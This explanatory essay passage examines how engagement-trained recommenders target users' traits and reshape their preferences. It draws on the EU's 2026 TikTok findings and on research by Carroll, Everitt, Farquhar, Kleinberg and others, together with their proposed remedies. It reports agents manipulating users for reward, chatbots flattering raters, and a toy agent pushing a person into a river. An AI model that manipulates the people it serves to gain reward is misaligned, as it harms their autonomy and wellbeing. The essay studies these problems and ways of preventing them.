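These findings mainly concern features that keep people scrolling whatever the algorithm picks. On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further and issued preliminary findings against the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. One official called this the first time the Commission had directly addressed recommendation based on engagement, according to the Armenian news report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (Mitk.am, 2026). The Commission objects that the more someone watches videos about topics such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends.

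Because this complaint is about targeting, the Commission needs to show only that TikTok did too little about the risk of responding to people's tastes in this way, not that the feed changed those tastes. When asked about radicalisation, which would have involved changes in people's views, another official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest.

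The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say explicitly, for instance by pressing the "not interested" button, and less to what their behaviour implies. Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, from Romania, reports that the Commission also suggested testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using watch time to recommend videos. Without watch time, TikTok's recommender would lose one of its main sources of information about what people find hard to stop watching. Merely offering an alternative seems to achieve little, as Mitk.am quotes an official as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the DSA already requires.

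TikTok says the findings misrepresent how its platform works. It can now examine the evidence, defend itself or propose changes. It settled an earlier DSA case, on advertising transparency, by agreeing to changes. At the time of the November findings, the Commission had not fined TikTok under the DSA.

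## Judging a change when the preferences themselves change

A music service that plays jazz to a rock fan until she prefers it has changed the taste by which she judges its recommendations. At the start she would have called an all-jazz playlist bad, and six months later she calls it excellent. The reward then reflects her later opinion only because the operator computes it from her responses at the time, which doesn't settle which opinion should count.

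### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that it can represent this disagreement. Their Dynamic Reward MDP keeps the usual states, s, and actions, a, and makes three changes:

- It adds Θ, the set of states of mind the user can be in. A state of mind, θ, covers anything that affects how the user evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
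- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), now covers the next state of mind too, so the agent's action can change the user's mind as well as the world.
- There is a separate reward function for every θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a user in state of mind θ would give to a step from s to s′.

The reward function for each state of mind also rates steps that happen while the user is in a different one, so the model can include what the rock fan thinks today of the jazz she will enjoy in six months. Carroll and colleagues argue that using a single reward function, with the state of mind treated as part of the state of the world, either leaves open which state of mind should be used to judge the change or implicitly defaults to whatever the user thinks at each moment.

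In their main example, a recommender can show a user conspiracy videos or leave him alone. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to being a sceptic if the recommender stops. As a sceptic, he rates each step at 10 if the recommender leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him the videos. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and the videos at 100. Over ten steps, starting as a sceptic, the totals are:

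| Who does the rating | Never show the videos | Always show them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sceptic, for all ten steps | 100 | −1,000 |
| The conspiracy theorist, for all ten steps | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever of them he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The sceptic and the conspiracy theorist rank the two policies in opposite orders. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best when judged from every state of mind the user could end up in.

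A reinforcement-learning recommender maximises the last row, since each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks. The agent does better by leaving him alone over one or two steps, but by converting him over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for changes that can't be undone. If the changed user gives higher ratings on average than the unchanged user ever could, the agent gains from making the change once its horizon is long enough.

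Comparing 800 with 100 shows that the man is better off converted only if his ratings before and after are on the same scale and it makes sense to add them up. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The ratings would also be easy to manipulate. If the sceptic knew how the total was calculated, he could rate the videos at −10,000 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by giving them an extremely high rating.

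### Eight yardsticks

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count:

| Yardstick | What it maximises or requires | In the conspiracy example | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present preferences | Each step, as rated by the user at that step | Shows the videos | Invites influence |
| Final preferences | All steps, as rated by the user at the end | Shows the videos | Invites influence even more |
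| Initial preferences | All steps, as rated by the user at the start | Leaves a sceptic alone, but shows a conspiracy theorist more | Locks preferences in, and can still change them |
| Natural preferences | Each step, as rated by the user he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Rules out improving on that course, and can still invite influence |
| Constrained present preferences | Present ratings, using only policies that leave his preferences on that course | Leaves him alone | Forbids too much |
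| Next step only | The present rating of the next step | Leaves a sceptic alone, but shows a conspiracy theorist more | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged preferences | All steps, as rated by one state of mind that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick, and influence is still possible |
| Unanimous improvement | No state of mind may rate the policy below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Forbids too much |

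One reason to judge a change by the user's final preferences is that people often understand a decision better afterwards, but this lets the agent shape the preferences used to judge it. In the conspiracy example, this method favours the videos even if there is only one step, because the converted user gives a score of 100 and the sceptic, if left alone, gives only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A flattering reply can win them over before they rate it.

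Judging the agent by the user's initial preferences removes its reason to change them, but may also keep the user from changing them himself. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later begins to have doubts, the best policy by this standard is to talk him out of his doubts. Asking him for his preferences again every few months might not help, since he would probably repeat the ones the agent had preserved.

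An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can also change that person a great deal. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, which he comes to hate, and he ends up miserable. In the terms used earlier, his change in preferences is a side effect, because his new ratings don't count towards the agent's total.

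Counting only the next step fails with clickbait, which people enjoy now but which makes them trust the feed less later. An agent that does this shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts the feed. An agent that adds up present ratings over a longer period shows news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because losing trust can no longer lower later ratings.

#### Unanimous improvement

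Carroll and colleagues propose the last yardstick themselves. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total of the ratings that state of mind θ would give. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it couldn't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. By this standard, all seven other yardsticks can lead to a policy that some version of the user considers worse than having no system at all.

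This lets every version of the user veto a change, which rules out some influence that seems harmless. Suppose the rock fan rates a rock track at 5 and a jazz track at 3, but would rate the jazz track at 8 once she came to like jazz. If doing nothing means playing rock, each jazz track scores 2 points lower than rock by her original ratings, so the music service isn't allowed to play any jazz.

Unanimity isn't entirely safe either. In another example from the paper, a man drinks less water than he means to, and an assistant can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. Under unanimous improvement, the assistant should make him somewhat anxious. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess.

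#### Why no formula settles it

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example, in which a tired woman is scrolling on her sofa and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the energised woman in this example and with the sceptic in the conspiracy example. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so a criterion based only on ratings and how they change must treat them alike.

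The paper concludes that all eight yardsticks either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers can stick to changes that are unambiguously good, which often means doing nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to judge changes in preferences.

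The toy examples show that each standard for judging a change can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the agent knows exactly how the user would rate everything in every state of mind. A real operator knows much less, so its problem is harder.

### Before, after, or both

A version of this problem arose in government policy before it arose with recommenders. A nudge is a small change in how options are presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out, which steers people without forbidding anything. Its defenders say a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024), who helped to popularise nudges, thinks it is reasonable to ask whether this means people's judgment before or after the nudge, since a nudge might make them like an outcome they would never have sought.

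The later judgment can mislead because people come to like what they are given. Carroll and colleagues point to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which discusses adaptive preferences, preference changes that people don't intend. In the title's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A feed could have this effect by leaving things out. Someone who used to enjoy long articles might stop missing them after a year without any in her feed. Judged by her final preferences, the feed would then be serving her perfectly.

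The fable suggests giving a preference less weight if it arose only because the alternatives were out of reach. By that test, the jazz fan's new taste counts in full as long as she could have kept listening to rock. The test is less helpful for the conspiracy theorist, who also could have watched something else.

The earlier judgment can mislead because people may not know what they are judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) argues that people can't know what being a vampire is like until they become one, so they have no good way to compare the two lives when deciding whether to do it. She calls such changes transformative experiences, and becoming a parent is the usual real example. According to *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, which examines her argument critically, she concludes that ordinary decision theory can't guide these choices because nobody can assign values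 to the outcomes in advance. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test from nudging gives no single answer here, since people might be happy whichever way they chose.

Most recommendations are very different from Paul's example of becoming a vampire. A rock fan can play one jazz track and get a fair idea of what to expect. A feed that slowly changes someone's religion or politics is closer to the example, but Paul writes about a person making a decision. The user of this feed never decides whether to change, because no single video causes the change and nobody asks him beforehand.

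Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has suggested two ways to count both judgments. In one, which Carroll and colleagues report, he objects that people's approval after a nudge proves little if the nudge manipulated them into approving, and proposes that they should approve both before and after. Unanimous improvement extends this idea to a whole series of actions.

The other is a theory of how to decide when your values may change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) takes a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. The blog post *choosing for changing selves i* applies the idea to parenthood. Someone deciding whether to have a child decides for all her selves, and she owes something even to her past selves, because they may have made sacrifices to get her where she is.

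An average avoids the vetoes that make unanimity so strict, but the result depends on the weights. In the conspiracy example, the recommender should leave the man alone only if the sceptic gets more than about 65% of the weight, and the ratings don't determine whether he should get that much. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would also be a mistake for a recommender, because it could then increase the conspiracy theorist's share by converting the man sooner.

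### Wanting two things at once

An agent that only targets inferred traits mostly avoids this problem because it leaves the user's preferences as they were. The user still wants the same things when judging the result as when receiving it, though years of targeting may change people as a side effect. But people can also want incompatible things at the same time. A compulsive gambler may click on a betting video while wishing that the feed hadn't shown it to him, and the click records only his desire to watch it.

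It isn't always clear whether a person's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The later request may mean that she has changed her mind or just that she is hungry.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips. Some guests want more, while others hope the host will take the bowl away. If they had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could safely refill it.

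Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". After each item, system 1 moves on to the next with probability p, whatever system 2 wants. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session is

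1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items system 2 wants, and the second covers those the user keeps consuming after system 2 would prefer to stop. System 2 anticipates this, so the user stops opening the app if the net value is negative.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the content harder to put down has the following effect:

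| Chance that system 1 takes over (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with a net value of zero. Everything seems fine to the platform until the user suddenly leaves. The platform can't detect the problem from session lengths, because better content can lengthen sessions too. If p stayed at 0 and system 2's interest lasted for 15 items instead of 10, the session would also be 15 items long, but it would be worth 7.5 to the user.

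The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as a record of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues allow that content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2, so tempting content isn't always bad. When content does both, longer sessions can be a good sign up to a point.

They do treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which means privileging some of her preferences over others. That seems easier to defend here than in the conspiracy example, because the user already wishes she could stop, and no one had to change her to make her wish it.

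The user's preferences are fixed in the model, so targeting alone can cause the harm. The better an agent gets at inferring what each person has trouble putting down, the more of their time it can take before they quit.

### What it costs to steer the feed

A user could try to teach the algorithm what she wants by refusing what tempts her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. One example is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. The platform favours the singer's songs because they keep the woman listening for longer.

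Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer's songs are worth 4. If she refuses one of the songs, the algorithm learns that she isn't one of the listeners who want them, and it switches to calm music. She gives up 4 once and gains 1 from each later recommendation, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, her horizon has to be longer than

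r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of what she would choose on reflection and r(a) is the value of the tempting item. If her horizon is shorter, she accepts every song and the algorithm goes on playing them. When the two values are close, the required horizon becomes very long. At 5 and 4.9 it is 50 recommendations, although she also loses less by giving in.

This threshold applies when so many other people want the singer's songs that the algorithm starts with them whatever this listener does. If fewer people want them, the listener can get calm music from the start.

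A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that effort is 0.5, and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music does. She can then accept up to about half of the songs and press the button to make her wishes clear, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. TikTok's "not interested" button, which the European Commission wants the company to take more seriously, is a button of this kind.

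Steering a real feed is probably harder. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, which is why a single refusal is enough. On a real platform, a skipped song could mean many things, and a user who had to refuse ten songs before the algorithm inferred her type would need to look dozens of recommendations ahead. Shirali also assumes that system 2 fully controls whether the user accepts an item. A compulsive gambler may not have that control, and if he can't refuse betting videos, he can't steer the feed this way, however far ahead he looks.

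## Changing the objective, the information or the training

Some listeners refuse songs to teach the algorithm what they want, but the operator could do this for them. The operator decides what the agent observes, what earns it reward, and how many later rewards count in its training. These decisions affect different parts of the recommendation diagram. Targeting depends on the path from the user's trait through the agent's records to its choice of posts. Shaping depends on the path from those posts through the user's opinions to the reward. Most remedies cut only one of these paths.

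### Withholding information

To remove the response incentive on age, a platform has to delete the age field and every other record through which age helps to predict clicks.

Deleting only some of those records makes the agent's guesses less accurate but still useful. In the earlier example, an agent that guessed users' political leaning correctly 80% of the time got 26 clicks per hundred posts. If deletions cut its accuracy to 55%, it would still get 21, compared with 20 with no information. Every optimal policy would still respond to the user's politics, though the platform would lose fewer clicks by forbidding the agent to do so.

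When a trait is rare, a weak guess about it may not change what the agent recommends. The agent that served the cyclist and the compulsive gambler needed to be 31% sure of a trait before switching to the matching item, and one click made it only 23% sure. These percentages were the same for both users, so if the platform kept only each user's latest response, clicks would never lead the agent to show the gambler betting content or the cyclist bicycles.

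An agent still has an incentive to shape users' preferences when information about them is withheld. In the 30-step example where opposing articles polarise users, pushing them this way adds 2.0 clicks if the agent knows the user's side and 2.2 if it doesn't. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Such a feed could still gain by changing its users if its operator trained it over a long horizon.

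### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues change the agent's reward but not its information. Their redesigned agent earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, whether or not the user clicks. In the diagram, an arrow from the model of the user's original opinions to the predicted clicks replaces the arrow from the influenced opinions to the clicks.

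The graphical tests for the two incentives now give different answers:

- Control: the posts can still change the user's opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to the reward. The diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them.
- Response: the agent still observes the model, which now affects the reward directly, so the observation is useful and its arrow stays. The path from the original opinions to the model to the posts is intact, and targeting continues.

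The earlier agent turned neutral users into partisans because partisans click 30% of political posts. The redesigned agent chooses posts using a model of the original, neutral user, which predicts clicks on 20% of political posts and 25% of apolitical ones. It therefore shows apolitical posts and gets five fewer actual clicks per hundred posts than the earlier agent.

The redesign also has a less obvious drawback. Once the agent has the model, the user's true opinions add no information about its reward, so they no longer have value of information. If the model wrongly labels a left-wing user as right-wing, the agent earns full reward for right-wing posts that she ignores, whereas an agent rewarded for real clicks would learn from the lack of clicks.

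The model also has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data comes from people who had already read dozens of recommended posts, its predictions include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. That would work best with data from users who had seen nothing else, but a platform has very little such data compared with its full logs.

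Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model becomes outdated. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own and clicks on the few political articles she gets. An agent that relies on the old model will keep showing her very few. Updating the model from her clicks would fix this, but her clicks also reflect the feed's influence on her. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that an operator would need to understand how preferences change naturally and how to distinguish those changes from ones the recommender caused.

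Regular updates to the user model can also bring back the control incentive. If the operator refits the model every month and the agent is trained to maximise total reward over several months, the agent can increase its reward in February by changing users in January, because the refitted model will reflect the change. The updates are safe only if the agent's training ignores rewards that come after the next update.

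Even a perfect model of the original user wouldn't keep her opinions fixed. If political posts suited the original user best, the redesigned agent would show her those posts, and she would still become a partisan.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this remedy. The paper calls part of the agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example, since designers would struggle to list which beliefs an agent should encourage. The designer divides the environment into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part that the agent may influence freely. Training then rewards only the effects of an action that don't pass through Z.

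To score an action a, the designer does the following:

1. Choose a default action ā, such as showing a random post.
2. Estimate how the delicate part would develop after the default. Call the result Z_ā.
3. Calculate the reward that a would earn if the delicate part developed as Z_ā, with everything else responding to a as usual.

The agent is now trained to maximise this score, which is the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive. If Z is the user's opinions and the default is apolitical posts, political posts score 20%, because that is how often a user who had stayed neutral would click on them.

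The estimate of Z_ā must not depend on the agent's present action, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the estimate: simulate a trusted default policy, specify a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part at its present value. The first two allow for natural change, and the third can use a fresh measurement at each decision, so a path-specific objective can be less out of date than a frozen model. Someone still has to measure opinions and forecast them. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the score without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a user who reads one feed while holding the opinions a different feed would have given her. A designer can calculate the score in a simulator if it models people accurately.

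#### The man in the river

In one of the paper's two experiments, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while the path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path.

But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a strength because the agent adapts to the actual state of the world. The same property means that a path-specific recommender will still target traits users already have. It has no incentive to make someone a compulsive gambler, but it will show betting content to a user who already is one.

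#### The recommendation experiment

The other experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, in which an outer loop repeatedly copies the most successful recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score the outer loop uses to choose which recommenders to copy. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 steps each time.

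All three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in interests by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty still changed about as much as before, which was the intention. Training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

Interests still drifted considerably with the new objective. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changes them, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing them the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when handled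 at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand influence from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

#### When two things change together

An agent without a control incentive may still change opinions systematically, as if it were aiming to. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with pointing out that this can happen when the delicate variable and the reward carry information about each other.

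Suppose baking videos give viewers a taste for baking and also teach them baking terms. The designer tells the agent to ignore changes in taste but lets it count changes in knowledge, which seem harmless. In the platform's logs, taste and knowledge always rise together, so a model in which knowledge causes later clicks fits the data as well as one in which taste does. If training produces the first model, holding taste fixed changes none of its predictions, and the agent keeps showing baking videos because of the clicks that the new taste will bring.

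Better data could separate the two, for instance data from people who learned the terms at work but never came to like baking. But such people are unusual, so an agent that relied on them would be choosing everyone's videos based on the behaviour of a few.

### A shorter horizon

Giving less weight to later rewards reduces the agent's incentive to shape user preferences, because shaping loses reward at first and gains it later. When the discount factor γ is zero, the agent has no reason to give up a click now for clicks later.

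An outer loop can still lead to shaping by reintroducing the longer horizon. A post such as an enraging headline can also change a user before she responds to it, so the control incentive remains even at γ = 0.

Shortening the horizon leaves the response incentive unchanged, because matching content to a trait earns reward immediately, as it did for the therapy chatbots. A very short horizon does stop an agent from giving up clicks to learn what a user is like, but the agent can still use whatever her ordinary behaviour reveals.

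Operators also lose some viewing. Pinterest's agent increased viewing by looking only a few steps ahead, and some of that increase may have come from things users want, such as a better order of videos or less clickbait.

### Estimating the change before deployment

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues assume that any recommender will influence its users' preferences. They want operators to estimate how a new recommender would change those preferences before deploying it, judge whether the change is acceptable, and, if it isn't, train the recommender to avoid it.

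#### Learning how preferences change

Earlier simulations relied on rules for preference change that researchers had written by hand. Carroll and colleagues learn these dynamics from records of what users saw and chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates (the lists of items on offer) and choices. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. A choice model converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next slate, with the more appealing items more likely.
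3. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the real ones, so nobody has to observe preferences directly.
4. To test a new recommender, the operator lets it pick a slate, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the history and repeats. The average over many runs is the forecast.

The researchers assume the choice model in step 2 instead of learning it. Without such an assumption, choices alone seem insufficient to infer preferences and how they change. In their tests, a somewhat wrong choice model did little damage. It also predicted choices less accurately, which an operator could notice.

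The old recommender has already changed existing users' preferences, so a forecast that starts from their present ones would miss that change. A second network therefore uses each user's later behaviour to estimate their initial preferences, and the operator can then simulate what a different recommender would have done from the first day.

#### Safe shifts

The operator can't tell from the forecast which preference changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, rather than defining bad changes. They flag any recommender whose users' preferences end up far from these shifts, though a flag may be a false alarm.

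They use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is natural change, which would ideally mean how a user's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and fully controlled that development. Since no such user exists, they substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks content at random.

The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

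D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ stands for her preferences then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Each product measures how much she values the item. If the rock fan who came to like jazz now values a jazz track at 8, but would have valued it at 3 if nothing had changed, the track adds 5 to the distance.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for each chosen item, based on the user's present, initial and natural preferences. Suppose the fan rates a rock track 5 under all three, for a total of 15. If she would never have come to like jazz on her own, the jazz track gets 8 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the recommender plays rock. If her rating of jazz would have risen naturally to 6, the jazz track gets 8 + 3 + 6 = 17, so the recommender plays jazz.

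#### The simulated comparison

Carroll and colleagues tested all this on simulated users, because real people's preferences can't be observed directly to check the answers. The simulation represents each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users start near 130° but choose less randomly near 80° and 270°, so a recommender has a built-in incentive to move them there to get more engagement.

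The table gives total scores for four recommenders, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, when training had direct access to those users.

| Chosen items judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
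| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one and concentrated users' preferences in one region far from where they began. The items users ended up choosing had negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less.

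The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, which the paper calls slight, though few operators would agree. The penalised recommender also served users' initial preferences better (scoring 6.21) than the ones they held at the time (5.28). Its high sum is weak evidence on its own, because its training maximised that sum. Plots of the users' preferences are better evidence, and they show the penalised system's users staying closer to both safe shifts.

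A real operator would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of users. The researchers trained that model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. They then trained recommenders against it, and these behaved much like the earlier ones. Their true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

The learned model was less reliable for checking recommenders. It estimated the penalised recommender's sum accurately, at 15.15, but put the unpenalised one's at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It still ranked the two correctly, but because it overestimated the worse recommender, an operator using a fixed threshold could have approved that recommender.

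Real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon agent would act on its incentive. Their penalty also leaves the control incentive in place, since users' preferences still affect every choice and therefore the reward. With the penalty, the agent gains less from shifting users towards preferences that would otherwise earn it more reward, and more from keeping them choosing what they would have liked under their initial or natural preferences. The response incentive also remains, because the agent needs to know those preferences to score well.

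### Keeping preferences where they were

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make unchanged preferences the whole objective. Their user and items are arrows of length one, and the user's affinity for an item is the product p·q, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After each recommendation, her preferences become

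p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one

where η is how easily she changes. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

Maximising affinity is very easy with such users, because the recommender can pick any item a user likes even slightly and show it forever, and the user's tastes will converge on it. Users who start with different tastes near the same item all converge on that item, which the paper calls mode collapse.

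The alternative reward is p₀·pₜ, which measures how close her current preferences are to her original ones. If no item in the catalogue matches her exactly, always showing the closest one fails because she drifts towards it and stays there. Choosing randomly between nearby items works much better. Suppose the two nearest items lie 30° to either side of her taste. If the recommender always shows one of them, her affinity for it rises from 0.87 to 1, but she ends up 30° from where she began. If it picks between them with equal probability, their pulls cancel out over time, so she stays near her original taste and affinity remains at about 0.87.

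Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate suitable probabilities for larger catalogues. With such a mixture, the total shortfall from perfect stability grows only with the logarithm of time, rather than in proportion to time as it does with a single fixed item. This result holds only if the catalogue has enough items around the user's taste and the user becomes less impressionable over time. If she stays equally impressionable, her preferences never settle, though with a small η they can stay close to the target.

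To choose the probabilities under this remedy, the agent has to infer the user's initial preferences, which it can do only from her reactions to recommendations that are already changing her. The response incentive therefore remains. The control incentive also remains, but it is now an incentive to keep her preferences as they were, even when she would like them to change. This is the main fault of judging people by their initial preferences, and it is absent from the model only because nothing but the recommender changes preferences there.

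### What platforms and language-model developers have tried

In practice, operators have mostly changed which responses they reward, for example by adding satisfaction questionnaires. Unlike watch time, a questionnaire can show that someone who kept watching regretted it. But users answer it after seeing the videos, so their answers can depend both on traits they already had and on tastes the feed has given them. An agent rewarded for those answers therefore still has an incentive to target the traits and shape the tastes. Safety data and filtering reduced the harm from chatbots trained on approval, but didn't reliably end it.

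Using stated preferences comes closer to the redesign by Everitt and colleagues if the operator collects them before the feed can influence them and keeps them fixed. However, they go stale, as they do in that redesign. Ranking a feed by stated preferences also doesn't necessarily reduce political hostility, as Milli and colleagues found when they re-ranked tweets this way.

Li and colleagues' correction for language-model recommenders rewards the agent only for what sets a user apart, so it should strengthen targeting, whereas withholding information should weaken it.

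User controls give the agent information that clicks lack, which is why a button for showing disinterest made steering easier in Shirali's model. A compulsive gambler could press such a button in a calm moment, and the agent could then distinguish him from someone who bets for fun. If the button only adds another signal to the reward, his clicks may still outweigh it. A setting that blocks betting content is stronger because predicted engagement cannot override it. But controls help only the people who use them, and hardly any TikTok users choose its non-personalised feed.

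The best field evidence for changing the ranking comes from Stray and colleagues' experiment, in which less polarising rankings reduced active time on the platforms little or not at all. The researchers reordered existing feeds and didn't retrain any platform's recommender, so the result shows that an operator can use a less divisive ranking without losing much active time, but not that the operator has removed an incentive.

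An operator could remove both incentives by giving the agent no information about individuals and rewarding it for the clicks that a fixed model of the average user predicts. Everyone would see the same list, and in the earlier example the agent would get 20 clicks per hundred posts instead of 26. Users' preferences could still change. Hązła and colleagues, whose work was the source of Dean and Morgenstern's model, proved that if people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, a population seeing the same randomly chosen content will almost surely split into two opposite camps in the long run.

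The table compares the remedies by the incentives they affect.

| Remedy | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding information about a trait | Response, if every useful proxy goes too | Control | Graphical proof by Everitt and colleagues; chatbots found gullible users from indirect clues |
| Rewarding clicks predicted for the original user | Control over opinions | Response | Graphical proof by Everitt and colleagues; needs an accurate, current model |
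| Path-specific objective | Control over whatever the designer marks as delicate | Response | Proof and simulation by Farquhar and colleagues; drift slowed but continued |
| Shorter horizon | Control that pays off only later | Response, and control that pays off at once | Unit tests by Krueger and colleagues; an outer loop can undo it |
| Penalising unsafe shifts | Neither, but harmful shaping pays less | Both | Simulation by Carroll and colleagues; engagement fell by 30% |
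| Rewarding stationary preferences | Neither, but control now favours keeping preferences still | Both | Proofs by Dean and Morgenstern in a simple model |
| Surveys as reward | Neither | Both | In use on at least one large platform; answers are open to influence |
| User controls | Response for content the user blocks outright | Both for everything else | Shirali's model; few TikTok users choose the non-personalised feed |
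| One list for everyone, scored by a fixed model | Both | Neither, though side effects remain | Follows from the diagram; loses all personalisation |
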